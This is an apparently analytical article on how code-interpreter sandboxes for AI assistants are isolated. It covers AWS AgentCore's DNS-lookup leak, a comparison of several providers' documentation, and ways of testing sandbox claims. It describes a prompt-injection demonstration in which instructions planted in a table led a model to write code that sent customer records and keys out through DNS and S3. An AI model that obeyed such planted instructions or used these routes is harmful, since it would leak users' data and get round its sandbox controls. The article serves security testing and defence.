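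Each session runs in its own Firecracker microVM. In a copy of the launch post, HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Introducing the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, AWS promised "complete isolation from other workloads and the broader AWS infrastructure". That promise concerns the boundaries with the host and with other tenants, and the findings described here did not involve an escape from the microVM. The security firm BeyondTrust, which reported the problem with lookups, praised AWS for using full virtual machines. (AWS itself, in *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, called the same thing a "containerized environment".)

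The network boundary depends on which of three modes the customer chooses:

- Public mode lets the code contact any address on the internet.
- Sandbox mode is the simple closed setting. The code can still use Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service.
- VPC mode connects the code to the customer's own private network in the cloud, where the customer sets the rules.

The earliest customers may not have had all three modes. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised*, from September 2025, lists only Public and Sandbox. AWS has since added VPC mode, but in July 2026 the web console instructions in its *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* still listed only the original two.

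### From the first report to the repair

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives most of the dates. The rest come from Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, which found the same gap independently.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that lookups can carry data out of Sandbox mode, with an initial severity of 8.1 out of 10 |
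| 4 September | AWS reproduces the problem |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces a fuller demonstration and acknowledges its impact |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has withdrawn the fix; Unit 42 submits its own report |
| 23 December | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it will change the documentation and not the behaviour |
| 30 December | AWS scores the severity at 7.5 and gives the researcher a $100 gift card |
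| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS blocks the lookups |

BeyondTrust's demonstration closely resembled the shop's situation. Its researchers planted instructions in a table, and a model that read the table wrote code to carry them out. The code then sent out customer records, keys and financial figures, all test data that BeyondTrust had put in storage. An outsider could also direct the code while it ran by putting instructions in the replies to its lookups. Neither BeyondTrust nor Unit 42 reports an attack on a real customer.

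AWS gave BeyondTrust little explanation for withdrawing the November fix. It cited "other factors" and said it was working on a more robust solution, but five weeks later it decided against a fix.

The fix came 30 days after BeyondTrust published, which suggests but doesn't prove that publicity changed AWS's mind. AWS had promised Unit 42 some internal fixes on 28 January, and Unit 42 doesn't say whether those included the lookups.

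### Three descriptions of the same setting

AWS changed its description of Sandbox mode twice.

| When | AWS's description of Sandbox mode | Lookups of outside names |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | "complete isolation with no external access" | Allowed |
| March 2026 | Limited external network access; the code can use S3 "and perform DNS resolution" | Allowed |
| May 2026 | "limited external network access to AWS services", with S3 named and lookups no longer mentioned | Blocked since 15 April |

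The original description was a guarantee, and a single lookup of an outside name disproved it. Sonrai Security noticed in 2025 that the description also conflicted with AWS's own instructions, which showed code in Sandbox mode using S3 over the network. A careful reader could therefore have doubted the word "complete" before anyone tested a lookup.

AWS's second description was accurate. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* recorded it in March 2026, around the time BeyondTrust published. But "perform DNS resolution" sounds like a technical convenience, and AWS did not explain that a lookup can carry a customer's data to an outsider, so only readers who already knew this would have recognised the phrase as a warning.

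The latest description, in AWS's *Resource management*, avoids the original error but promises less isolation than the product now provides. A reader could take "to AWS services" to mean that the code can contact nothing else, but AWS doesn't state this. Its instructions for creating an interpreter omit those words and offer only an "Environment with limited external network access". The Japanese translation had the same wording as the latest description in August 2026, so the old claim is gone there too. Neither version states plainly that lookups of outside names fail, so if AWS allowed them again, customers would have trouble showing that it had broken a documented promise.

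### Did AWS intend to allow the lookups?

AWS said in a public statement, which BeyondTrust reproduces, that its services were "operating as expected" and that it had enabled lookups so that code could use S3. BeyondTrust accepted that customers had wanted access to S3, but replied that the lookups violated the clear expectation of isolation AWS had created.

The need for S3 access explains only part of the behaviour. Unit 42 looked up an AWS service and then an unrelated public website from inside Sandbox mode, and both lookups succeeded. S3 access doesn't require looking up unrelated websites. The April repair confirmed this, because S3 names still resolve even though outside names no longer do.

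AWS may have had a practical reason to leave lookups open in November, such as a fix that broke a customer's system, but it has not given one. "Operating as expected" is also hard to reconcile with deploying a fix for the same behaviour and scoring its severity at 7.5. A company can intend a behaviour and later recognise that it is dangerous, but that danger is a reason to warn the customers it had promised something else.

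### Credentials and the default role

How much data the lookups could expose depended on the permissions of the interpreter's role.

Sonrai Security found that code in Sandbox mode could read the role's temporary credentials from the cloud metadata address. AWS filtered submitted code for such requests, but Sonrai reported that the filter was easy to evade. Someone who copied the credentials out could use the role's permissions from outside the sandbox, including permissions for services that Sandbox mode blocks. A developer might reasonably think those permissions were harmless, because the mode blocks connections to most AWS services.

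In Sonrai's scenario, the attacker is a person who is allowed to run code in the interpreter and sees the output directly, so they don't need lookups to get the credentials out. The lookups mattered a great deal to the planted cell's author, who has no such access.

AWS told Sonrai that access to the credentials was expected and that customers were responsible for configuring roles properly. It then published *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which warns that any code in the virtual machine can obtain the credentials in any network mode. AWS advises customers to grant only the permissions a task needs, and never more than the people who can run code in the interpreter already have.

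The default role in AWS's own starter toolkit for AgentCore did not follow this advice. According to BeyondTrust, it could read every S3 storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the DynamoDB database service and to every credential in Secrets Manager. With this role, a script that needed only one table of orders could have read all the shop's stored passwords and keys. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* also criticises AgentCore's broad permissions.

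Developers could make the same mistake without the toolkit. The example in AWS's *Resource and session management* lets any part of AgentCore use the role, so a role created this way for another part of the platform also works for Code Interpreter. BeyondTrust notes that those other parts may need stored secrets, but an interpreter doesn't.

The shop could avoid the problem by giving the interpreter no role. BeyondTrust explains in *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* that the role is optional for Code Interpreter and that an interpreter without one has no credentials to expose. The assistant's software can upload files of up to 100 MB directly, enough for a table with several thousand rows.

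Unit 42 found a related weakness in AgentCore's metadata service, which handed out credentials without requiring a session token. The missing requirement mattered most in AgentCore Runtime, which runs the agent's own software, because an outsider could have used a common type of web flaw there to obtain the agent's credentials. It mattered much less in Code Interpreter, where any code can request a token for itself. Newly deployed agents have required the token since 14 February 2026, but Code Interpreter may still answer requests without one in accounts that used AgentCore before that date.

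### A retest of all three modes

On 26 April 2026, eleven days after the repair, the cloud consultant Gebala ran the same test script in each mode in AWS's Frankfurt region. His article, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Gebala, 2026), promotes cloud-audit, an open-source AWS scanner that he discloses he wrote, and invites readers to book a call about their own systems, so he gains if readers worry about their settings. His results are easy to check, however, because he published the method and the test cost him eight cents.

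| Configuration | Lookups of outside names | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Succeeded | Succeeded to every address tested |
| Sandbox | Failed | Succeeded to S3, but to none of the other three AWS services tested |
| VPC, without a DNS firewall | Succeeded | Succeeded only through the private link to AWS that he had set up |
| VPC, with a DNS firewall | Failed | Succeeded only through the same link |

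AWS had told customers that VPC mode "provides complete network isolation", and security experts also recommended it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo urged administrators to move critical data from Sandbox mode to VPC mode immediately. But by late April, Sandbox mode blocked outside DNS lookups, while VPC mode allowed them for any customer who had moved without adding a DNS firewall.

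The cause is the DNS resolver that comes with every VPC, as in Mikhalev's experiment. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* states that connected tools can by default "communicate only with resources inside the same VPC". This is true of ordinary connections but not of DNS lookups, and the original description of Sandbox mode had the same fault. AWS mentioned control over lookups in its public statement and recommended a DNS firewall to Unit 42, but a customer who reads only the page on configuring VPC mode could miss this advice.

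Gebala looked up ordinary names and did not try to send any data out. His measurements are sound within that limit, but his account of the history is weaker. He concludes that AWS had tightened Sandbox mode before Unit 42 published on 7 April, and suggests that Unit 42 may have been describing Public mode. A test on 26 April can't establish either claim. BeyondTrust dates the repair to 15 April, and AWS had confirmed that Sandbox mode allowed lookups.

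### Storage that belongs to someone else

The repair left S3 open. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* shows that code in Sandbox mode could read from and write to storage areas in other organisations' accounts if their owners permitted it. The attacker in the shop's case could therefore collect the customer records from such an area, just as from the storage service on the shop's allowlist.

Gebala believed that an attacker could use S3 this way only if the interpreter's role had permission to write to the attacker's storage, and he recommended narrower roles as the defence. Sonrai found that the code needed no role. A narrow role still protects the shop's other data, but it doesn't stop the code from sending the uploaded table out of the sandbox.

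Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability, because AWS documents S3 access and customers use it. AWS can't know which storage areas each customer needs, and restricting access now could break working systems. But AWS currently says only that the code "can access Amazon S3 for data operations". Many readers would assume this meant only their own storage, and AWS could correct that by adding half a sentence.

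In VPC mode, customers can limit S3 access by routing the traffic through a gateway that allows only listed storage areas. To close both routes, the shop would need VPC mode, a DNS firewall and, if the code uses S3, the gateway's list.

AWS Config, a service that compares customers' settings with a set of rules, also has a rule that tests whether an interpreter uses a private network. The rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks an interpreter as non-compliant if it uses either Public or Sandbox mode, so a customer who chose Sandbox mode for its isolation would fail the test.

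The rule helps find interpreters that need attention, but it checks only the mode, so it would pass the VPC configuration in which Gebala's outside lookups succeeded. It also covers only interpreters that customers create. AWS supplies a ready-made one too, but Gebala found that it didn't appear when he listed interpreters with AWS's software, so customers have to check for its use separately.

### Was correcting the text enough?

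AWS's December decision was defensible, because blocking lookups might have broken systems that customers depended on, and those who needed tighter control could use VPC mode. For customers who had not yet built anything, correcting the documentation would have been enough, provided it also explained the risk, because they could then choose between the two modes.

Revising the documentation didn't remove the permissions that existing customers had already granted because of the earlier claim. Unit 42 thinks users often gave interpreters in Sandbox mode powerful roles that they would never have allowed in Public mode. It offers no figures, but doing so would have been sensible, since a role is less dangerous if nothing can leave the sandbox.

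Customers also rarely reread the documentation of a product that works, and BeyondTrust's timeline includes no notice to them. Tutorials Dojo's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Cheat Sheet*, last updated in December 2025, still contained the old claim of "no external network access" in September 2026. Even BeyondTrust, which added a note about the repair to the top of its article, left an answer further down stating that Sandbox mode allows lookups.

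Customers who noticed the correction and wanted to change their interpreter's network mode had to replace the interpreter, according to AWS, and update any software that referred to the old one. VPC mode also needs its own network rules. Gebala's first three attempts to run code in it timed out because a firewall rule was missing.

Customers would also have struggled to find out whether they had already lost data. By default, AWS's audit log doesn't record when code runs in an interpreter. Customers can turn this on, but the log still leaves out the code itself, which they have to capture through a separate setting. Those who trusted the sandbox had little reason to turn on either setting.

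The delay makes the remedy look even weaker. AWS reproduced the problem on 4 September but did not announce its decision to change the text until 23 December, 110 days later. Companies have good reason to keep a flaw quiet while they repair it, because a public warning also informs attackers. But AWS could have withdrawn the words "complete isolation" in September without explaining why. Once it had decided against a repair, that reason for secrecy no longer applied, and customers needed a direct warning.

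The correction was therefore necessary, but it wasn't enough for customers who had relied on the earlier claim. AWS should have written to everyone with an interpreter in Sandbox mode, explained what data could leave the sandbox, and told them to review their roles. The April repair automatically closed the lookup route for all of them, but it can't undo an earlier leak. The role's temporary credentials would have expired long ago, but a password that the default role could read from Secrets Manager might still work today, and a customer who never heard of the problem has no reason to change it.

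## What do today's tools state about their isolation?

The AgentCore case turned on a few words about one setting. Several other companies offer similar tools, and a customer such as the shop has to choose among them mainly from their public documentation. Eight questions cover what the shop needs to know:

1. Type of boundary: does a container, a userspace kernel or a virtual machine separate the code from the host?
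2. Separation of tenants: what keeps one customer's code away from another's?
3. Egress: can the code contact other machines, including through DNS lookups?
4. File access: which files can the code read and change?
5. Credentials: does the sandbox hold any, and can the code read them?
6. Lifetime and retention: when does the sandbox end, and how long does the provider keep its data?
7. Resource limits: how much memory, disk space and processor time can the code use?
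8. Behaviour on failure: what happens if the sandbox cannot start or the code reaches a limit?

Providers revise their documentation often, so each answer needs a date. The answers here come from these pages as they stood in 2026:

- Anthropic's page on its code execution tool, 15 November
- OpenAI's page on Code Interpreter, 10 November, and three others that cover the same containers: OpenAI's *Shell*, 30 May; OpenAI's *Containers*, 25 November; and OpenAI's account of its data controls, 6 November
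- Google's *Code execution*, which covers the Gemini API, 25 September
- Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* and Microsoft's guide to using these "dynamic sessions", both 15 May, and Microsoft's settings for groups of sessions, 14 May
- Oracle's page on its own Code Interpreter, 17 May

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
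| Type of boundary | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not found | Stated | Partly stated |
| Separation of tenants | Stated | Not found | Not found | Stated | Not found |
| Egress, including DNS | Stated | Depends on a setting | Not found | Depends on a setting | Partly stated |
| File access | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated |
| Credentials | Not found | Stated | Not found | Depends on a setting | Not found |
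| Lifetime and retention | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Resource limits | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |
| Behaviour on failure | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated |

"Stated" means that the provider explicitly answers the main question. "Partly stated" means that it answers only part of the question or leaves an important term undefined. "Not found" means only that these pages contain no answer. The protection may still exist, and the provider may describe it elsewhere. Google, for example, develops gVisor and has the means to isolate this code well, so a missing statement isn't evidence that it fails to do so. A tool with more "stated" entries is easier to judge but not necessarily safer.

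### Hosts, tenants and files

Microsoft is the most specific about the boundary, describing each session as "fully isolated by a Hyper-V boundary" (Hyper-V is its virtualization software). Anthropic describes a "Linux-based container", which could share the host's kernel or be a virtual machine, as OpenAI says its own container is.

Anthropic promises full isolation between containers and ties each one to a workspace, the part of a customer's account that a request belongs to. This separates the shop from other companies, but the assistant's software, which chooses a container by sending its ID, must still keep the shop's own users apart.

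Microsoft's documentation says that sessions are isolated from one another, but that a valid access token gives access to every session in a pool, so the application must make sure that each user reaches only their own. Its advice on naming sessions is less consistent, since it suggests using the user's ID as the session identifier but also recommends identifiers that an attacker couldn't guess. A guessable identifier does little harm unless a user can obtain the token or influence the choice of identifier.

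Microsoft says that users can access everything in a session, including files and environment variables, and that customers should upload sensitive data only if they trust those users. OpenAI names a working directory, `/mnt/data`, and says that shell commands run without administrator rights, but these details don't establish what the code can read. OpenAI also automatically copies any file in the model's input into the Code Interpreter container. If the employee attaches a salary table so that the model can answer a question about it, the scripts can read that table too.

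Anthropic says it limits file access to the "workspace directory only". But in its example, Claude saves a number under `/tmp`, normally a separate directory for temporary files, and reads it back in a later request. Either Anthropic counts `/tmp` as part of the workspace or the limit is looser than it sounds. The shop would probably lose nothing either way, since the container holds only the shop's files and some software, but it couldn't take that statement literally.

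### Ways out of the sandbox

Anthropic states that internet access is "completely disabled" and that the container allows no outbound network requests. This doesn't mention DNS lookups but covers them, because they are outbound requests. Oracle's "no external network access" is weaker, because a lookup first goes to a resolver that may be on the provider's internal network, and a customer can't tell whether Oracle counts such a lookup as external access.

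OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound access by default. To enable it, an administrator must first set an allowlist of domains for the whole organisation, and the developer must then set one for the container. A request for a domain outside the organisation's list fails. Microsoft's setting for outbound access has two values, `EgressDisabled` (the default) and `EgressEnabled`.

None of these statements mentions DNS, although AgentCore had shown by March 2026 why it matters. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many providers' models, covered it in September in the documentation for its own shell tool. It says that the platform provides name resolution and that settings inside the container can't override it. It also says that an allowlist entry for `example.com` doesn't cover subdomains and that refused requests end in a connection error. It doesn't say whether the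 platform refuses to look up names that aren't on the allowlist.

OpenAI warns developers to put only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data on the allowlist, but its example on the same page allows `github.com`, where anyone can open an account. A developer who copied this example for the shop's assistant would recreate the problem with the approved storage service.

Data can also leave Anthropic's sandbox without a network connection. With a feature called programmatic tool calling, code inside the container can call the other tools that the developer has given the model. If one of those tools sends email, a script might be able to pass customer records to it directly, without the model first copying them into a message. Text from the internet can also enter a container that has no internet access, because Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools use the sandbox to filter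 their results. The statement about outbound requests can be true in both cases, so the shop has to consider the whole set of tools.

### How long the sandbox and its data last

The providers give very different lifetimes:

- Anthropic's containers expire 30 days after creation. After about 5 minutes without activity, Anthropic checkpoints the container, and a later request within the 30 days restores it.
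- OpenAI's Code Interpreter containers expire after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then discards their data and can't recover it.
- Microsoft's customers choose an idle period of 300 to 3,600 seconds, after which Microsoft destroys the session.
- Oracle's containers expire after 20 minutes of inactivity, and the customer has to upload the files again.
- Google gives the "code environment" a maximum runtime of 30 seconds, without explaining whether anything survives until the next run.

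The expiry time that Anthropic's software returns with each container is a shorter, rolling value and doesn't show the 30-day limit. At OpenAI, any operation on a container, even listing or deleting its files, restarts the 20-minute countdown, so a program that checks on a container regularly could keep it alive indefinitely.

Anthropic keeps container data from its code execution tool, including uploaded files and results, for up to 30 days. Files that the code creates in Anthropic's file storage service stay until the customer deletes them. The tool isn't eligible for Anthropic's zero data retention arrangement.

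OpenAI deletes a container's data when the container expires or the customer deletes it, but this doesn't delete what the script printed. According to OpenAI, the service through which developers use Code Interpreter stores responses for at least 30 days by default. Logs kept to detect abuse may also contain prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days. If the shop's script prints a few rows of the customer table, those rows could remain stored for a month after the container is gone. Approved customers can arrange to have their content excluded from both the stored responses and the logs, with some exceptions.

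The shorter container life still helps the shop. A planted program or altered library has at least 20 minutes to affect a later task in an OpenAI container, but could have 30 days in an Anthropic container that the shop keeps reusing.

### Credentials, limits and failures

OpenAI states that it uses the placeholder design for any secret a customer supplies for an allowed domain, so neither the model nor the code receives the real value. The comparable setting in Microsoft's sessions controls whether code may use a managed identity, through which Azure grants access to other services. Microsoft turns this setting off by default for custom containers and warns that any program in the session can obtain access tokens once it is on.

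Anthropic's page doesn't say whether its container holds credentials. (The "Content Credentials" that it describes are signed labels on images and recordings, and have nothing to do with access.)

In addition to the processor and memory limits, Anthropic states a disk limit of 5 GiB and, with programmatic tool calling, a 90-second limit on each block of Python. It says a whole tool call also has a time limit but gives no figure. OpenAI offers containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory, with 1 GB as the default. Oracle offers the same sizes but makes all of a customer's containers share 64 GB, so one container of the largest size uses the whole allowance. Microsoft publishes a maximum of 600 sessions, which limits how many sandboxes a customer can run at once but not how much one script can consume.

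All five providers describe some failures. Anthropic lists error codes for a tool that is unavailable or a call that runs too long, and Google says the model may regenerate its code up to 5 times after an error. According to Microsoft's guide, the service removes a session if its container exits unexpectedly and returns an error on the next request, but the guide also states that a request for a missing session creates a new one.

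These are failures of the tool or the code. None of the five tools states that it will refuse to run code if the isolation is missing. Hosted services probably do refuse, since they start all code through the sandbox, but the shop can't see a provider's internal logs and would get no warning if a service ran code without isolation.

### Similar tools, different answers

A statement about one sandbox may be wrong for another from the same company. OpenAI also offers hosted sandboxes for agents that work on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's page of 26 October, these allow outbound network access by default, unlike Code Interpreter and the hosted shell. Developers can block this access or restrict it to up to 100 exact host names. The sandboxes can be deleted after an hour without activity, but connected ones receive regular signals that keep them alive even between tasks. A developer who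 knew only the Code Interpreter documentation could unknowingly move the customer table into an environment with outbound network access.

Microsoft also has two products. Its *Dynamic Sessions and Sandboxes*, from September, contrasts the sessions compared here with Sandboxes, a newer product still in preview. Customers can suspend a sandbox, save a snapshot and restore it, so the claim that sessions are temporary doesn't apply to Sandboxes.

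The same tool can also run on different companies' machines. OpenAI says that its hosted shell has no outbound network access "by default". In June, Microsoft wrote that hosted containers in its own version, which developers use through Azure, don't have outbound network access, but didn't say "by default". Oracle's Code Interpreter uses OpenAI's format, and Oracle refers readers to OpenAI's documentation for the syntax, though its examples use xAI models. But the code runs on Oracle's service, so the shop can't use OpenAI's description of its virtual machines to learn how Oracle isolates the code.

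### An example about installing packages

Examples can mislead readers even when the security statement is clear. On 28 October 2025, Anthropic's page said that Claude could use shell commands for "system operations and package management", and it introduced one example as a way to check system information and "install packages". A developer could reasonably conclude that the sandbox could download packages from a public registry and so had some internet access.

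Further down, the same page said that internet access was completely disabled. The example itself asked Claude only to check the Python version and list the installed packages. Many readers would have taken "install packages" to mean downloading them, but Python can also install a package from a file the user has uploaded, so the two passages didn't strictly contradict each other.

By 24 August 2026, Anthropic had added to its documentation that the container has no internet access and that Claude therefore can't download or install additional packages at runtime. The November 2026 page repeats this and also includes it in the opening explanation of how the tool works. Over the same period, memory rose from 1 GiB to 5 GiB, but the statement on outbound requests barely changed. The explanation improved by connecting the security rule to installing packages, a task developers often attempt.

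It is just as risky to infer that a network is closed because users can't install packages. Google says you "can't install your own libraries" in the Gemini API's environment. That could be because the network is closed, or because Google forbids installation in an environment that can reach the internet, so the shop can't use the sentence as evidence about egress.

### Words and the tests they allow

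Every provider except Google describes its tool with some combination of "secure", "isolated" and "sandboxed". The table lists what, if anything, would disprove each claim.

| Wording | Provider | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "secure" | Anthropic, Oracle | No particular event |
| "enterprise-grade security" | Microsoft, March 2025 | No particular event |
| "fully sandboxed virtual machine" | OpenAI | For "virtual machine", proof that the code shares the host's kernel; for "fully sandboxed", no particular event |
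| "fully isolated by a Hyper-V boundary" | Microsoft | Proof that sessions run without Hyper-V or share one virtual machine |
| "Full isolation from host system and other containers" | Anthropic | Code that reads or changes something belonging to the host or another customer |
| "no external network access" | Oracle | A message from the code that reaches a machine outside Oracle's network |
| "No outbound network requests allowed" | Anthropic | Any request or lookup that leaves the container |

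The word "secure" is too vague to be a guarantee because it doesn't identify an attacker, an asset or an event that the provider rules out. If code escaped from a "secure" container, the provider could still say that it had taken reasonable precautions. "Sandboxed" is vague in the same way. OpenCode, for example, uses "sandbox" to mean a Git worktree.

A claim of isolation can be tested once the provider says what the sandbox is isolated from. Anthropic names the host and other containers, which makes its claim much stronger than Oracle's "isolated container". Its claim of "full" isolation is also very ambitious. Read strictly, it would be false if one container could learn anything about another by timing a shared processor cache, and few providers could honestly rule that out on shared machines. Anthropic probably means that files, memory and processes are isolated, and saying so would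 make the claim narrower and more believable.

Some of these tests are much easier than others. The shop could try a network request from its own container, but it can't inspect the host to confirm that Hyper-V is running there, so it has to trust Microsoft or an auditor on that claim.

Tool documentation often mixes precise claims with vague ones. In March 2025, Microsoft wrote that each session ran in its own Hyper-V sandbox, "providing enterprise-grade security and isolation". The quoted phrase adds nothing to the checkable claim that sessions use Hyper-V. In the next sentence, Microsoft said that customers could "optionally" enable network isolation, but by May 2026 it described blocked outbound traffic as the default. The default may have changed, or the older wording may have been imprecise. Customers who set up sessions in 2025 should check the setting itself.

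### Why providers might leave details out

The documentation gives no reasons for its omissions, but providers could have several. The most familiar is that attackers can use details such as the kernel and processor versions that some sandboxes leaked in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study. This is a good reason to withhold version numbers, but a much weaker reason to withhold whether lookups leave the sandbox. An attacker with an ordinary account can test that in seconds, so omitting it mostly keeps the information from customers who don't test.

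OpenAI's practice suggests that publishing the general design is acceptable. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, March 2026), an engineering post, explains that all outbound requests from OpenAI's hosted containers pass through a proxy, which enforces the allowlist and inserts secrets for approved destinations. *Sandbox security*, OpenAI's advice to developers on environments for its agents, states that generated code can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment has. Neither disclosure gives an attacker a flaw to exploit.

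Providers may also want to be free to change the product. OpenAI says that its hosted shell currently runs on Debian 12, a version of Linux, and that this "may change over time". If it promised a particular virtual machine monitor, it would have to rewrite the promise whenever it switched. But customers mostly need a result, such as that no lookup leaves the sandbox, and a provider can promise that result while remaining free to change the mechanism behind it.

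AWS's experience with "complete isolation" is a reason to write precise statements, even though lawyers may prefer general words because a customer could hold the company to a precise sentence. A broad claim can be easier to break than a narrow one, and AWS would have faced less criticism if it had listed the open routes instead of making an absolute promise.

The last possible reason is that developers come to these pages to get a tool working, and long security explanations would get in their way. That justifies a short introduction but not leaving the answer out, since OpenRouter explained name resolution, allowlist entries and refused requests in a few lines, and Anthropic clarified its position on packages in one sentence.

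## How can a stated guarantee be checked?

Customers can test some of a provider's statements themselves. A guarantee rules out an event, so a tester can try to cause it, and one success disproves the guarantee. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how the tester ran the test.

### Turning a sentence into a test

Anthropic states that its container allows no outbound network requests. Before testing this, the shop should restate it precisely enough that nobody can dispute the result: code in this container, with these settings, can't cause any message to reach a machine outside it. Under that wording, a DNS lookup counts as a failure.

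Next, the shop needs a destination for messages sent from the sandbox. It can register a domain and run the domain's web server and name server, so that its own logs record every visit and lookup. The script contains an invented customer record with a unique string. If the sandbox leaks the record, the leak exposes no real customer data, and the shop can find the message in its logs by searching for the string.

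The script then tries the forbidden action in three ways. It sends a web request to the server by name, sends another to its IP address, and looks up a name in the shop's domain that nobody has looked up before. The name has to be new because resolvers cache recent answers, and a lookup answered from the cache never reaches the shop's name server.

The shop should write this script itself rather than ask the model to "try to reach the internet". The model may refuse or write faulty code, and neither result is evidence about the sandbox.

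These tests stay within the shop's own account and machines. The shop has no right to try to break into the provider's host, which also serves other customers, unless the provider invites such attempts under set rules, as Vercel did with its bounty programme. The shop can test far more on a laptop or server it owns.

### Why the view from inside is not enough

Suppose the script prints "connection failed". The shop still doesn't know whether anything left the sandbox.

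If the sandbox blocks connections but allows DNS lookups, the lookup still goes out, but the script reports only that the connection failed. A firewall may also let a request out and drop the reply, so the script reports a timeout even though the invented record is already in the server's log. The tester therefore has to read the logs outside the sandbox as well as the script's output, and should allow time for delayed messages to arrive.

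A test can also wrongly report that a blocked request succeeded. This can happen when a filtering proxy answers the request with its own refusal page and the test script counts any response as a successful connection.

A test also needs an action that should succeed. A forbidden request can fail because of a misspelled address, a missing library or a server that is down, and from inside the sandbox these failures look much like a block. Running the same script on an ordinary machine with internet access shows whether the request can reach its destination. Inside the sandbox, the script should also do something permitted, such as writing its output file or contacting a domain on the allowlist.

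When Gebala retested AgentCore in VPC mode, he got timeouts at first. If he had taken them as a sign of isolation, he would have missed the lookups that succeeded once the code ran.

The tester should save the raw output from both sides, together with the date, region, product version, network mode, role and allowlist. Customers often can't see which version of a hosted tool they are using, so the date may be the only way to tell two versions apart. For example, the same script in AgentCore's Sandbox mode would have produced opposite results on 14 and 16 April 2026.

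Updates can break a guarantee that used to hold, so the test has to run again after each one. The Docker flaw that sent keys to unapproved servers first appeared in version 0.43.0. The test also has to run after a restart, because another Docker flaw left one type of traffic unblocked only after the background software restarted.

The other boundaries need the same treatment with different bait:

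- To test a read-only folder, the tester puts a dummy file in it, tries to change the file from inside, and then looks at it from the host.
- To test separation between sessions, the tester puts a marked file in one session and searches for it from another, using only accounts the tester owns.
- To test whether a sandbox fails closed, the tester removes a component it needs on a spare machine and checks whether a harmless command still runs.

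Wu and colleagues found that a file uploaded in one session of OpenAI's GPT sandbox was accessible from another, according to the summary of their work in *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025).

### SandboxEval's 51 tests

SandboxEval, by Rabin and colleagues, is a ready-made set of tests for people who run code from language models to evaluate it. It tests 51 properties of a Linux environment, each with a short Python program. Rabin and colleagues noticed that researchers sometimes run such code on a personal laptop with few or no protections, and that machine learning researchers may not know how their host environment is configured.

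| Group | Tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed information | 19 | Read the names and values of environment variables |
| Changes to files and permissions | 17 | Modify a writable file |
| External communication | 8 | Look up a domain name |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk |

The researchers wrote the programs by hand. They had also asked three versions of Code Llama, a family of programming models, to generate them, but on average only about 16% of the output was valid code. Removing the explanatory text raised this to 40%, though most of the valid programs still couldn't run without changes.

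Rabin and colleagues assumed that the environment might be badly misconfigured, so they avoided doing real damage. The information tests ran as written because they only read data. For changes to files, the programs checked whether the code had the necessary permissions but didn't use them. For communication and dangerous operations, they used harmless stand-ins. For example, code that can write random bytes to arbitrary directories might be able to fill the disk. They acknowledge that a successful stand-in indicates a risk but doesn't guarantee that the real action would succeed.

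Each test result is "Accessed", "Denied" or "Unknown". "Denied" covers both refused permissions and any other test that didn't return the expected result. A broken test could therefore make the sandbox look more secure than it is, which is another reason to also run every test in an environment where it should return "Accessed".

The study examined one sandbox, a running copy of Dyff, which is an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff ran the untrusted code under gVisor as an ordinary user, with limits on time and resources. It also blocked all network traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. The researchers ran tests on a research laptop for comparison.

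On Dyff, every attempt at external communication and every dangerous operation failed. On the laptop, all the communication routes worked, and so did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The laptop results are more useful because they show that those tests can succeed when nothing stops them.

Several results prompted the researchers to review Dyff's configuration, including its network rules and the folders that code could write to. Code in the container could also read environment variables containing keys and network addresses, and the researchers reviewed whether the container needed them. A customer who tested only the network would have missed those keys.

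Other results looked worse than they were. The tests found 5,901 writable files, but the only writable directories were `/proc`, which mainly describes the user's own running processes, and `/tmp`, which holds temporary files. Someone who knows the system has to judge whether each "Accessed" result matters. Rabin and colleagues include some tests for completeness that may be irrelevant to a given installation.

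Rabin and colleagues report that code couldn't reach an *external* DNS server, but this result alone doesn't rule out leaks through DNS lookups. In AWS's private networks, code could send data out through the *internal* resolver, which forwarded its queries. A test that contacts an outside DNS server directly would fail to connect there and miss the leak. The shop's test avoids this problem because its name server records the lookup whether it arrives directly or through a resolver.

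### A flow that prints its own evidence

SandboxEval tests what an environment permits in general. GitLab's narrower test, built for its own agent platform, compares particular documented rules with what happens. The rules are easy to get wrong because both a group's owner and a project's maintainer can write them. In flexible mode, GitLab adds a project's allowlist to the group's. In strict mode, it ignores the project's allowlist but still applies the project's denylist.

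The test, called Sandbox Probe, is an agent flow in which the agent runs two scripts and posts their output as comments on a GitLab issue (a task page). The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results. One script lists the expected and actual result of each check, and the other gives the raw output of the commands, so a reader can look for mistakes in the first script's list.

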